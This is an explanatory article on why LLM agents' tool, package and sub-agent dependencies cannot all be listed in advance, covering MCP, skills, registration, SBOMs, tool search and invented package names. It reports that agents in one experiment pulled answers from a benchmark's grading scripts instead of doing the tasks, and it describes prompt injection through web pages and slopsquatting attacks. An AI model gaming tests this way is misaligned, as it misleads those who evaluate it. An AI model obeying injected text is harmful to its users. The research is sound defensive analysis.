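# Unlisted dependencies in LLM agents that call tools and delegate tasks

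## How agents call tools, delegate tasks and get registered

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. An LLM agent is a program built around such a model that lets the model look things up, run commands, edit files or send messages. It runs until the task ends or someone stops it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and gather information, and one agent often passes parts of the job to others.

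An agent relies on many things that its developer did not make. It may query a search service, install a package (a bundle of ready-made code), read a web page, or pass a subtask to an agent that another company runs. A dependency is anything outside the agent's own model and instructions whose content, behaviour or availability can change what the agent does. Organisations keep lists of dependencies so that, for instance, when researchers find a malicious package, whoever runs an agent can check whether that agent used it. Registration is when someone records and approves the agent's components. Because an agent picks some of its dependencies later, while it works, this list is often incomplete.

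### One tool call, step by step

A tool is an operation that the model can request, such as a database query or a web search. The model cannot carry out the operation itself. It emits structured text that names the tool, and a program called the harness carries out the call. The harness also provides the model with its tools and enforces permissions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes this loop, and other makers' agents work in much the same way.

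Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The harness sends the model the question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model responds by calling `get_weather` with the argument `{"location": "San Francisco, CA"}`. The harness reads the name and the argument, runs the matching function, and sends a new request containing the original question, the call and the result. The model then replies that the temperature is 15 degrees Celsius with some cloud. If it had made another call instead, the harness would have repeated the process, which ends when the model responds without a tool call.

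The result of each call enters the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. A forecast, a web page or an error message can therefore change which tool the agent calls next and with what arguments. Nobody fixes the number or order of the calls beforehand. The model receives a tool's schema and results but not its code, so it cannot detect a change in that code unless the results change too.

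Whether a developer's code can refuse a tool call depends on where the tool runs. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that developers write and run in their own applications. For common jobs such as running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or editing files, Anthropic publishes a standard schema and has trained the model on it, but the developer's application still does the work. Web search and some other tools run on Anthropic's servers, where a single request can set off several searches before the developer receives any response. The response shows which searches ran and what they returned, but the developer's code had no chance to refuse any of them.

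Developers can hand over the whole harness as well as single tools. OpenAI can run the harness and store the agent's progress, provide a software kit that runs the loop inside the developer's application, or give direct access to the model to developers who want to build the loop themselves. Either the developer or the model's maker may therefore hold the fullest record of what an agent did.

### Servers and skills

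Connecting every agent to every tool by hand would duplicate a great deal of work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, lets a server offer tools to any agent that follows the same rules. The project reported that by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

An MCP server is a program, on the same computer or elsewhere, that responds to two main requests about tools. `tools/list` returns each tool's name, description and argument schema, with optional extras such as an output schema. `tools/call` takes a tool's name and arguments and returns the result. The harness controls which servers the agent may connect to, so a developer who connects a server approves one address and receives a set of tools that somebody else maintains. The Model Context Protocol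 specification allows this set to change over time and to differ with the caller's access rights. It recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but leaves the design of any such check to whoever builds the harness.

A list of tool names alone does not identify which tools an agent called. The specification recommends that tool names be unique within a server but not across servers, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The servers themselves may also share a name.

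An agent can get operations from an MCP server and know-how from an agent skill. A skill is a reusable folder that an agent loads when a task calls for it. It contains a file of instructions and often some scripts. For example, a skill for PDF files might explain how to fill in forms and include a program that extracts the text. In the format described in Agent Skills' *Specification*, agents load skills in stages to save space in the context. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description, around 100 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a few characters long). It loads the full instructions when it activates a skill, and opens scripts and reference files only as needed.

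The instruction file must include a name and a description. Its optional fields cover the licence, free-form metadata, the tools the skill may use without further approval, and compatibility. The compatibility field is free text, where an author can write, for example, that the skill requires Docker and internet access. No field holds a structured list of the packages that the scripts need. Agent Skills recommends, but does not require, that scripts be self-contained or document their dependencies clearly.

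### Agents that call other agents

A sub-agent is an agent that receives a subtask from another agent and returns a result. Developers use sub-agents to divide large jobs and to keep long search results or log files out of the main agent's context. In a simple arrangement, the main agent calls the sub-agent as a tool. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a research assistant with a `summarize_text` tool that runs a separate summarising agent. The research assistant calls the tool, receives the summary and stays responsible for the answer to the user.

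In a handoff, control of the conversation moves to another agent. For example, a customer-service agent that recognises a refund request can pass the customer to a refund agent, which then replies directly. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that a handoff is also presented to the model as a tool, with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. By default, the refund agent receives the whole previous conversation, but the developer can add a filter. Docker's *Handoff Tool* also distinguishes delegating a subtask, where the result comes back, from handing off, where the receiving agent continues with the user. Docker's agents can hand off only to agents declared in the same configuration file.

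The choice also affects which records exist afterwards. Cloudflare's *Agents as tools* documents a design in which the called agent has its own storage, messages and tools. The calling model gets a summary, while the calling agent keeps a small register of the runs it started, so that a developer can open each one later. The runs stay stored until the application clears them. An auditor with only the calling agent's conversation would see a call and a summary, and would have to open the called agent's run to find out which tools it had used.

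Delegation has become routine in coding agents, as their makers' documentation from 2026 shows. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent normally starts with an empty context and a task description that the main agent's model writes, and it returns a summary. It inherits most of the main agent's tools, and its definition can also connect it to an MCP server that the main agent does not have. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may start its own sub-agents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. Up to 20 can run at once by default, and there is no limit on the total per session. Users define sub-agents in short text files, or have the agent write the files, and Claude Code usually picks up a new or edited definition within seconds, without a restart.

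OpenAI began more cautiously with Codex, its coding agent. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents* says that Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks. The defaults allowed one layer of nesting and six open threads, and the guide warned that deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation. By September, OpenAI let ChatGPT delegate suitable work on its own initiative at "Ultra", the highest effort setting, though users still had to ask at other settings. Developers who build on OpenAI's managed harness can switch sub-agents on with one setting and cap how many run at once.

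### What registration means

Registration happens at three levels, in code, in a catalogue and in an official register. These levels differ in who writes the record and how close it comes to the running program.

The most detailed record is usually in the agent's code. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that, with Anthropic's models, the developer lists the tools in a parameter of the request to the model. Agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, wrap this in their own constructs. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small program that defines a research agent with a web-search tool and a possible handoff to an operations agent. The operations agent has a tool on an MCP server for sending email, marked as always requiring approval. Code of this kind typically records the name, description and arguments of each tool, the address of each server,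 each agent's model and instructions, and any approval rule.

The same program illustrates three kinds of dependency that are easy to confuse. Declared dependencies are those listed in the registration. The research agent's entry declares a search tool and a handoff. Reachable dependencies are everything an agent could call, given its tools and permissions. Here they include the email tool, which the research agent can reach through the handoff even though its entry does not mention email. Used dependencies are those that a particular run called. If the model searches and then answers the user, the run uses only the search tool.

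Harnesses differ in how much of this they settle before they start. OpenDev, an open-source coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), discovers its skills, then registers its sub-agents and then builds the main agent, all before the user's first prompt. But it finds tools from MCP servers on demand and then rebuilds the list of tools that it gives the model. An earlier version put off building the prompt until the first run, and tools that arrived after the first call did not appear to the model until someone refreshed the list by hand. OpenDev uses a central tool registry. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 public agent projects and found such registries dominant, with MCP and plugin systems emerging beside them.

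A catalogue entry describes a component for people who did not write it. Public catalogues let developers publish packages, MCP servers or skills for anyone to find, while a company's internal catalogue lists the tools and agents its staff may use. An entry typically gives the component's name, publisher or owner, a short description, its version and where to get the code or reach the service. A company may add who approved the component and which teams may use it. The entry for an MCP server mostly points to the server, and the current list of tools comes from the server itself. Catalogues vary considerably in what they check or enforce.

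Official registers of AI systems serve public accountability and describe each system as a product. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Each entry must name the provider and the system, and state the system's intended purpose, the data it takes in, its basic operating logic, whether it is on the market and in which member states. A citizen or an inspector can use the entry to find out who is responsible for the system. Entries do not list individual tools or packages, so an agent could replace most of its tools and its entry might still be correct.

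### How ordinary software lists its dependencies

Software developers have had to list dependencies for much longer, and most proposals about agents are modeled on the documents they use. A manifest is a file where a developer names the packages a program needs directly, usually with a range of acceptable versions. A small website's manifest might name two packages and accept version 4.2 or any later 4.x release of one of them. Those packages need other packages, which need others in turn. These further dependencies, which the manifest does not name, are called transitive dependencies.

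A package manager, the program that fetches packages, works through the whole dependency tree and picks one version of each package that satisfies every stated range. It records these exact versions, including those of transitive packages, in a lockfile. In most systems the lockfile also holds a cryptographic hash of each package, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the package's content. Fixing a component to one exact version is called pinning. On another computer, the package manager can use the lockfile to install the same packages, whereas the manifest alone might lead it to install newer ones. The MCP format has no equivalent for individual tools, because a tool definition contains no version field. Some of Anthropic's own tools come closer, because the developer declares them by a type name that includes a date.

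A software maker can give customers or regulators similar information in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory that typically lists each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. A hospital with SBOMs for all its systems can search them for a package newly found to be flawed. Wang and colleagues note that SBOMs in practice cover software packages and that the newer AI bills of materials add models and datasets. They argue that a bill of materials for agents should also record which agents can invoke which tools, how information moves through memory, and what approvals sensitive actions require.

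Manifests, lockfiles and SBOMs work as well as they do because a package manager usually resolves dependencies, turning each name into one specific piece of code, before the program runs. The program then loads its packages from a fixed set, however long it runs and whatever its users type. Some ordinary programs also load plugins after they start, and many call web services whose operators can change them at any time, but in most programs a developer wrote each of these calls into the code, where a reader can find them. An agent's harness has a lockfile too, which can be accurate for the harness's own libraries, but the model picks its tools, and sometimes installs new packages, after that file is complete.

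## Why an agent's dependencies cannot all be listed in advance

Agents differ greatly in how much the model's choices during a run add to the registered list of dependencies. For some agents, a developer can list every dependency in advance, but for others, a developer can list only the places where the agent may look for them.

### Three sets and the gap between them

Let D be the set of declared dependencies, R the set of reachable ones and U the set that one run uses, including whatever a tool or another agent brings in while working for it. D stays as it was on the day of approval. R changes whenever somebody publishes a tool, edits a server or alters a permission, and U can differ from one run to the next. The gap is everything that a run used and the registration did not declare:

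G = U − D

An agent can only use what it can reach, so the set of things it uses (U) always lies inside the set of things it can reach (R). If the listed dependencies (D) include everything in R, no run can have an unlisted dependency, whatever the model chooses. A developer can therefore list an agent's dependencies completely without predicting the model's choices, provided R is small enough to write out and does not change afterwards. The dispute over whether anyone can list an agent's dependencies in advance is mostly about whether R meets these two conditions.

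Declaring more dependencies does not always help. A registration could include "any web page" and "any package in the public catalogue", which would technically leave no dependency undeclared. But nobody could tell from it whether the agent had installed a particular flawed package.

People most often consult a software inventory to find out whether a product contains a vulnerable component. The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, sets out what such an inventory should contain. According to *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements*, a summary by FOSSA, which sells tools for tracking software components, the guidance asks for every component, including transitive ones, with no minimum depth. This is so that customers who don't find a vulnerable component in the inventory can conclude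 that the product is unaffected. That conclusion is sound only if the inventory lists every dependency, and an agent may use a package that its inventory doesn't list.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as one dependency. If the registration records only names, a tool still counts as the same dependency after its operator rewrites it. If the registration records names and exact versions, the rewritten tool counts as a new, unlisted dependency and adds to the gap.

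The dependencies an agent uses can differ from those listed for four reasons. First, the model chooses tools, pages and packages during the run, after the list is complete. Second, a listed component brings in transitive dependencies. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) examined 1.43 million agent skills and found that inspecting only the root skill is insufficient. Third, a component's content can change while its name stays the same. Fourth, an agent can delegate to another agent whose tools appear in a different registration or in none.

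Several proposals for agent inventories try to get closer to R. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that agents lack an inventory of what the system has permission to do. Wang and colleagues built AgentFlow, an analysis program that can recover part of R from an agent's code, but only a record of the run can show U.

### Stochastic dependency resolution

*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the way an agent chooses its tools "stochastic dependency resolution", where "stochastic" means involving chance. In ordinary software, a line such as `import numpy` is resolved to a specific file with a specific hash before deployment. An agent instead meets a need such as "compare fares to Lisbon" with whichever tool the model finds suitable at that moment. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the agent may choose a different tool on a second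 run.

Jiang and colleagues compare two supply chains, meaning everything that other people contribute to a working system. In the static chain of ordinary software, developers get libraries and binaries from vendors they can identify, and can check signatures or scan for flaws before anything runs. In an agent's runtime chain, the dependencies are documents, tools and APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), which the agent acquires while it works. The runtime chain can also loop, because an agent may edit a shared page that it or another agent later reads as input, whereas a package in the static chain does not supply the packages it needs. Besides looking for flaws in code, as they do in the static chain, attackers can also plant wording in the runtime chain that changes what the model decides to do.

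Jiang and colleagues describe the runtime chain as "difficult to enumerate in advance". This claim is more cautious than saying that enumeration is impossible, and easier to defend.

Their running example is an agent that books travel. Suppose its registration lists four dependencies: a web search tool, a catalogue of further tools, another company's hotel-booking agent, and a payment service. A user asks for a flight to a conference in Lisbon and a room near the venue. The run might go as follows.

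| Step | Declared | Used but not declared |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for the venue and reads the conference website | Web search tool | Conference website |
| It looks in the catalogue for a way to compare fares and picks a tool | Catalogue | Fare tool |
| The harness installs the fare tool | | Two packages that the fare tool needs |
| The agent calls the fare tool with the dates | | Airline data service that the fare tool queries |
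| It asks the hotel agent for a room near the venue | Hotel agent | Room-rate service that the hotel agent queries |
| It pays for both bookings | Payment service | The payment service's new version, if the registration recorded the old one |

The run used ten dependencies, counted by name, and the registration declared four of them. If the registration also recorded exact versions, the payment service would count as undeclared too, leaving three of the ten declared.

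The conference website is in the table even though nobody installed it. Had it announced a change of venue, the agent would have looked for a room in another part of the city, so the page meets the definition of a dependency. The fare tool went through three stages, which Jiang and colleagues call discovery, implementation and invocation. Discovery turns an intention into a tool's identifier, implementation loads the code behind the identifier, and invocation runs the code. They write the last stage as

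Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

where T is the tool, θ the arguments, C the context of the call (such as credentials and accessible resources), o the output and Δ the side effects. In an ordinary program, discovery and most of the loading are over before the program runs. In the travel agent, all three stages come after registration. The output o then enters the model's context, where it can affect the next discovery.

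A developer could have taken three of the six names out of the gap by removing the catalogue, declaring one fare tool and pinning its two packages. The conference website would have remained, because any agent that searches the web will read pages that nobody listed.

### One entry that covers thousands of programs

An agent's registration usually lists a shell, which runs typed commands, as a single tool with a name such as `bash`. The entry is correct, but a reader learns very little from it, because the agent can use the shell to start any program on the computer and, if the network is open, to download others.

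Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, measured how much activity a single shell entry in a dependency list can cover. They gave two models the same office tasks through different sets of tools, including a shell alone and a catalogue of typed tools, each with a fixed name and argument format. They sorted commands into 12 families, among them file utilities, programs that fetch web addresses, and package installers. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, the median shell call contained four commands. This count leaves out repeated passes through a loop and any code embedded in a command, so it understates the activity. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, the median call had only one or two commands but ran to 12 lines of code, much of it small programs the model had written for the task.

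Some agents also reached things that the researchers had not meant them to use. While Mak and colleagues were developing the experiment, agents with a shell found TheAgentCompany's public code repository and extracted answers from its grading scripts instead of doing the work. The repository was a used dependency that appeared in no tool list. The researchers blocked network access to it for the reported runs, which removed one element from R.

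In another version of the experiment, Mak and colleagues encouraged the agents to save useful scripts and reuse them. On TheAgentCompany, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 21 such tools and called 12 of them in later tasks. On APEX-Agents, the two models together called scripts named `extract_text.py` in 254 of 960 combinations of task and model, and the typed catalogue had no direct counterpart for these scripts. Nobody could have registered these tools before the agents wrote them.

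The length of a tool list is a poor guide to what an agent can reach. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a coding agent that had eight tools for files, search, web pages and commands with a version that kept only the shell. (Both versions also had some tools for planning and memory.) The second version could still read, search and edit files through the shell. Models that were good at shell commands worked effectively this way and at much lower cost, while weaker ones did better with all eight tools.

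An agent with a browser can use web services that are not on a developer's list, and one with a package installer can add unlisted packages. Deleting an entry from the list may also change less than the developer expects. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers remove a tool that a task needs, to see whether the agent recognises that it can no longer finish. The method requires a fixed pool of tools, because removing one does not guarantee that the task is impossible if agents can find outside tools themselves.

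### A complete list of tools and a million sequences

Suppose a developer takes away the shell, the browser and the installer and declares exactly ten tools. Every call in every run now goes to a listed tool. But if a run makes six calls, and each call can go to any of the ten, there are

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000,000

possible ordered sequences. In general, n tools and k calls allow n to the power k. An eleventh tool would raise the number to 1,771,561. These figures count only the names of the tools, and each call also has arguments, which are often free text.

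The order of an agent's steps matters because steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of a database read followed by an email to someone outside the company, which together may leak data. Access control can remove the email tool, but in most implementations it cannot block emails only after a certain read. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, confirmed 365 security flaws in 20 popular open-source agent applications, and 302 of them required several tools in combination.

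Models use only a small fraction of the possible tool sequences. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with ten simulated tools. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences, depending on the model. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar range of 2.3 to 4.2 with three tools. A developer who tests an agent on its usual tasks can probably record most of the common sequences.

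This evidence is limited because ten repeats can reveal at most ten sequences, and may well miss one that occurs once in a thousand runs. The tasks were also short. Even the hard ones averaged about three calls, and three calls to ten tools allow only 1,000 sequences. Users of a deployed agent will also ask for things that nobody tested.

If an agent has ten declared tools and no way to reach others, G can be empty even though nearly all the sequences remain unwritten. With a complete list of dependencies, we can tell whether an agent could have used a flawed component, but not what it may do with sound ones.

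### When a complete list is possible

The set argument also shows what a complete list requires. The developer must fix the tools in the agent's code. The tools must run locally, with a lockfile that pins them and every package they depend on. The agent must have no shell, installer or network access, and must not delegate to agents outside the registration. Each condition closes off at least one of the four sources. Fixed tools limit the model's choice to listed items, the lockfile covers transitive dependencies and drift, and the ban on outside delegation excludes other agents' tools. If the model runs on its maker's servers, the harness needs a connection to it, but no tool needs to share that connection.

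Under these conditions R is finite and does not change, so a developer can copy it into D. A complete list is therefore impossible for the travel agent but possible for an agent that can only look up, add and multiply figures from a fixed table. Yagubyan's test agent comes close to meeting these conditions, since its ten simulated tools always return the same output for the same input.

A more practical example is the catalogue that Mak and colleagues used for APEX-Agents. They fixed it to the version of 5 June 2026 and recorded each tool's name, description and argument schema, and an identifier for the software environment the tools ran in. A July version added two servers for financial data, one of which could draw on a paid outside service, but the experiment kept to the June list of 20 typed tools. One arrangement, called programmatic tool calling, gave the model some of the flexibility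 of a shell by letting it write short programs that looped over the tools or combined them, but these programs could not act on anything outside the catalogue.

Agents restricted to a fixed catalogue of tools performed worse. Agents with only a shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than agents calling typed tools directly on TheAgentCompany, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents. They also beat agents using programmatic tool calling, by about 21 and 8 points respectively. The difference varied widely by field, and was smallest in corporate law and largest in software engineering. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where a company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue.

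Many agents fall between the two extremes. Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most enterprise agents then in use did not have unconstrained code execution, and Wei observed that systems with a narrow purpose often keep a deliberately limited set of tools. However, of the 70 projects Wei examined, 14.3 per cent discovered and integrated tools through MCP, and 10 per cent had a plugin system with dynamic loading. Even without a shell, an agent of either kind may have a short registration and an R that can change from one day to the next.

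For such agents, a registration can at least show where it is incomplete. FOSSA notes that the 2021 version of the SBOM guidance already called for software makers to communicate "known unknowns" where they had not listed every dependency. A register of agents could do the same by marking a shell, a browser or a remote MCP server as an open entry, meaning that the agent can use it to reach things the register does not name. This takes little work, and it keeps readers from assuming that an agent doesn't use something because it isn't listed.

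Even a complete list of an agent's components would not fully show how the agent behaves, so it would still need testing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an agent bill of materials that covers model weights, prompts and memory as well as tools, but notes that version numbers cannot fully describe how a model behaves.

### Ordinary software was already open-ended

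A software engineer might say that none of this is new, since programs have loaded plugins and called web services for decades. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) lists dynamic loading, late binding (deciding only during execution which code to run) and federated services among the reasons static inventories already fall short.

The web is the clearest case. *A Study of Third-party Resources Loading on Web* (2022) describes a hypothetical example in which bbc.com loads a script from widgets.com, and the script loads more content from ads.com. The BBC's developers chose widgets.com but may never have heard of ads.com. *The Chain of Implicit Trust* (2019) found that around half of the websites it examined let third parties load further third parties.

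Even for a single program, tools can fail to list everything it calls. Java programs can use reflection, which lets them work out the name of a component while running and then load it. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026) cites a test in which OPAL, a tool that maps which parts of a program call which others, resolved only 6 of 16 reflection cases. OPAL gives no warning when it misses such a call, so a security analyst may assume the called code is unreachable.

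The objection is right that the gap existed before agents, and the static column in Jiang and colleagues' comparison describes a more orderly situation than most developers work in. Variation between runs also occurs outside agents, since an advertising slot on a web page may load a different company's code at each visit. Two remaining differences seem to matter more.

In a conventional program, dependencies that cannot be listed in advance enter at particular lines of code, such as reflective calls, plugin loaders and calls to web services. An analyst can find these lines, and *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* proposes that analysis tools point out every one to the user. An agent with a catalogue or a shell has no comparable short list of places, because the model may choose something new after each tool result.

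The other difference is in what makes the choice. A plugin loader follows rules that a programmer wrote, and a change in the wording of a web page will not make it load a different plugin unless one of those rules refers to that page. A model chooses by reading text, which includes tool descriptions, web pages and earlier results as well as the user's request. This exposes it to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the attack works because a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. On the travel agent's run, a sentence on the conference website that recommended a certain booking tool could have been enough to bring that tool into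 U.

SQL injection is a version of this mistake in ordinary software, where a database executes part of a user's input as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the input separately. The NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have such a complete remedy, although developers can train models to prioritize real instructions and can try to detect attacks. Without a complete remedy, outsiders who can get text in front of an agent with an open R will have some influence over which dependencies it uses.

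## How models choose tools and packages during a task

An undeclared tool or package can enter a run in two ways. The harness may search a catalogue during the task and load whatever matches, or the model may name a package or server from memory, producing the name from patterns in its training data without looking it up. The travel agent found its fare tool through a catalogue. With a shell, it could have typed an install command for a fare-comparison package from memory.

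### Searching a catalogue on demand

Harnesses search for tools because long tool lists cost money and make models less accurate. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that the definitions of 58 tools from five common MCP servers take up about 55,000 tokens of context before the user has asked for anything. According to Anthropic's documentation for agent developers, models also choose tools less accurately once a harness has loaded more than 30 to 50 of them. Longer contexts may not solve the problem, since *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) cites evidence that models use information much less well once the context passes tens of thousands of tokens. Some catalogues are also too large to fit. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, by Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), describes one with about 8,200 tools, whose definitions total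 roughly 1.76 million tokens.

Before any task begins, a search service indexes the tool catalogue, storing each tool's name, description and arguments in a form it can compare with a request. Some indexes record words, while others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A developer's description of a tool may have little in common with the way a user asks for it, so Red Hat's *A Practical Approach to Smart Tool Retrieval for Enterprise AI Agents* (2025) recommends Tool2Vec, which averages the embeddings of example questions for each tool.

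During the task, the model writes a query, such as "compare fares from London to Lisbon", and the service ranks the tools against it. Partee and colleagues' system ranks them in two stages. It first combines a score for shared words (BM25, a standard method) with a score from embeddings. A slower model then reads the query together with each leading candidate and reorders the candidates. The harness loads the definitions of the top five tools into the context, and the model can call them from then on.

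In Anthropic's kit for building agents, loaded tools remain available until the harness condenses the older part of the conversation, and then the agent has to search again. In most of the Claude Code sessions that Partee and colleagues ran, the list still contained tools from an earlier session, so the tools available to an agent depended partly on previous work.

A tool search can add undeclared dependencies if it can return tools that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes two modes. If OpenAI runs the search, it covers only the functions and servers that the developer listed in the request. If the developer's application runs it, the application can return tools that were not in the original request. OpenAI treats this as an advanced use and advises developers to validate the schemas and expose only trusted definitions. In Partee and colleagues' system, an agent can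 search only the tools that its organisation has allowed, but the catalogue can change daily, so an organisation that allowed the whole catalogue would also be allowing any tools added later.

Search makes models more accurate when there are many tools. In Anthropic's internal tests in 2025, it raised accuracy from 49 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent for Opus 4.5. But search often misses a tool that the query needs. Partee and colleagues tested a search system sold by their employer, Arcade, on ToolRet, a public benchmark of 7,961 queries over 44,453 tools. The top ten results included every necessary tool for 45.2 per cent of queries, against 28.8 per cent with BM25 alone. This measure is strict, because a search that finds one of two necessary tools scores zero, but it is sensible, because an agent that has to find a record and then edit it needs both tools.

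Results were much better in complete sessions with a catalogue of 100 tools. The first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions with Codex. In the other 23, it missed 24 required calls, and Partee and colleagues attribute only one of these to the ranking. Most of the misses occurred because of how the agent divided up the task, which meant it never searched for some of the tools it needed. A run's dependencies therefore vary with the wording of the model's queries as well as the contents of the catalogue. Returning more results would not necessarily help. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) points out that too many tools crowd the context and make selection harder, while too few can leave out something the agent needs later.

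Developers with only a few tools have little reason to use search. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools. A fixed list is also easier to declare.

### Old names from training data

A model that names a package from memory can only draw on its training data, some of which is out of date. In November 2026 the security vendor Glow published a study of agents that install deprecated MCP servers, meaning servers whose owners have stopped maintaining them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that Glow's research group, Glow Labs, reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested such a server. In 98 per cent of them, the outdated name seems to have come from the model's training. In the remaining 2 per cent, users had specifically requested the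 deprecated package.

In one documented case, a developer asked for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent chose an older reference server by Anthropic, from an archive that will get no more security updates, according to its notice. Glow Labs found the same pattern in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow Labs calculated the 98 per cent figure only from sessions that had already gone wrong, so it does not measure how often agents choose a deprecated server when they need one. The source of each name is also an inference. Help Net Security does not give the number of sessions, and Glow sells security products, so it gains if companies worry about the problem. Still, the documented cases show that agents do choose deprecated servers, and the old packages are clearly in use. npm, the main public catalogue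 of JavaScript packages, has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of them since July 2025, although the count does not distinguish agents from people and automated builds.

Nobody is fixing the old servers, and Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in them. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker could exploit it through prompt injection to run any command on the developer's machine. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not repair it. Nobody has yet seen an attack that uses the flaw.

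Agents start these servers with `npx`, which downloads and runs a package without adding it to the project's manifest, so a scanner that reads manifests will not find them.

### Names that the model invents

Models also produce names of packages that have never existed. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone collects these names by asking a model many programming questions, registers one with malicious code inside, and waits for a model to suggest it to somebody else. The attack takes little effort because anyone with an email address can register a package on npm or PyPI, its Python counterpart, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

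Spracklen and colleagues made the original measurement, using 576,000 pieces of code generated by 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6 to 5.0 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model (one that anyone can download) of the five, had a rate similar to the others, but the best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024.

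Churilov checked every name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Earlier versions of the work used lists of package names from 2025, and the new checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Much of the difference came from correct code, because a Python package's name can differ from the name a program imports.

An agent that tries to install a package under an invented name gains a dependency only if somebody has registered that name. Otherwise the installation fails. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered about six months later. One of these packages carried malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. If models invent 4 per cent of the package names they mention and 1 per cent of invented names are registered, roughly one mention in 2,500 would lead to a stranger's package. This assumes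 that the registered names come up as often as the others, but an attacker would presumably pick the common ones. All five models had 104 invented names in common, and whoever registered one of those could reach the users of several companies' models.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, and people registered names from it no faster than unpublished ones. However, the test was small and could have detected only a rise from 1 per cent to about 10.5 per cent or more. The models also still suggest at least 23 names that once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries have since removed.

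Churilov tested models that answered from memory, and notes that agents able to look packages up might not make these errors.

### What sways the choice between equivalent tools

Even after a good search, the model often has several suitable tools to choose from. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, for instance five that forecast the weather, and wrote 100 questions for each group. They asked each question five times and rotated the list so that every service came first once. They measured a model's bias towards particular services as

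δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where K is the number of equivalent services and Pᵢ is the share of calls that went to service i. With five services, δ is 0 if the model uses them all equally and 0.8 if it always picks the same one. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. In other words, between a quarter and a little over a third of calls would have had to go elsewhere for the shares to be equal. Most of the models favoured the same services. Where they had no strong favourite, they tended to go by position in the list.

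The best predictor of a service's share of calls was how closely its description matched the wording of the question, but this and the other features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured explained less than 40 per cent of the variation. Training explains some of the rest. When they trained a small model further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single language-identification service, that service's share rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent. Ordinary training data may have a similar effect on packages. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models preferred widely used libraries to equivalent, less popular ones, and sometimes replaced a cloud service in existing code with another provider's without being asked.

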